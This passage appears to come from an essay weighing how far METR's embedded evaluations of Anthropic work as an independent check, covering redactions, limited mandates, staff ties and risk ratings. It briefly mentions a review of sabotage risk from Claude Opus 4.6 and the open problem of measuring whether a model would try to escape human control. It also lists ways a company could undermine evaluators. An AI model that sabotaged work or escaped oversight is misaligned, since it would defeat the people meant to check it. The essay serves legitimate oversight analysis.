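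Two weeks later METR used its fuller access to publish its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is only useful if somebody notices when a model crosses it, and this outside opinion came almost four months after the date it concerned.

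METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, gives readers less to check. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason for a company that worries about the pace of AI, but a company that wanted to hide how fast it was going could give the same one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes its first pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. Its evaluators at Anthropic now see more than they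 did in the pilot, but the public has to take more on trust about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has. METR also admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work under the rules for financial auditors. The objection about authority seems right, and it weakens the banking comparison, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are weaker evidence of bias, because METR has published conclusions that embarrass Anthropic, but they are still a good reason to want a second evaluator who knows nobody there.

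Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Even a better evaluator with full access would therefore have little to audit. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that other researchers can debate what it means.

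A company that wanted to undermine embedded evaluators could narrow their assignment, redact their evidence, end their access or wait for them to become friends with the company's staff. Most of these tactics leave traces if the evaluators have the right to report them, as METR does with redactions. A narrow assignment is the easiest to overlook. METR is studying how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and no one has asked it whether the company's founding reasons still hold.

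In July, METR judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a premise that every new model weakens. In February, reviewing an earlier report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had judged the risk "very low but not negligible". METR's reports cover different models and ask somewhat different questions, so their ratings can't be compared directly. But an outsider can check in each new report whether the risk is low because the safeguards work, or still only because the model is not capable enough to do much harm. If Anthropic's models become clearly more capable and limited ability is still the only reason the risk is low, the company's premise that it can build powerful AI safely will be hard to defend.
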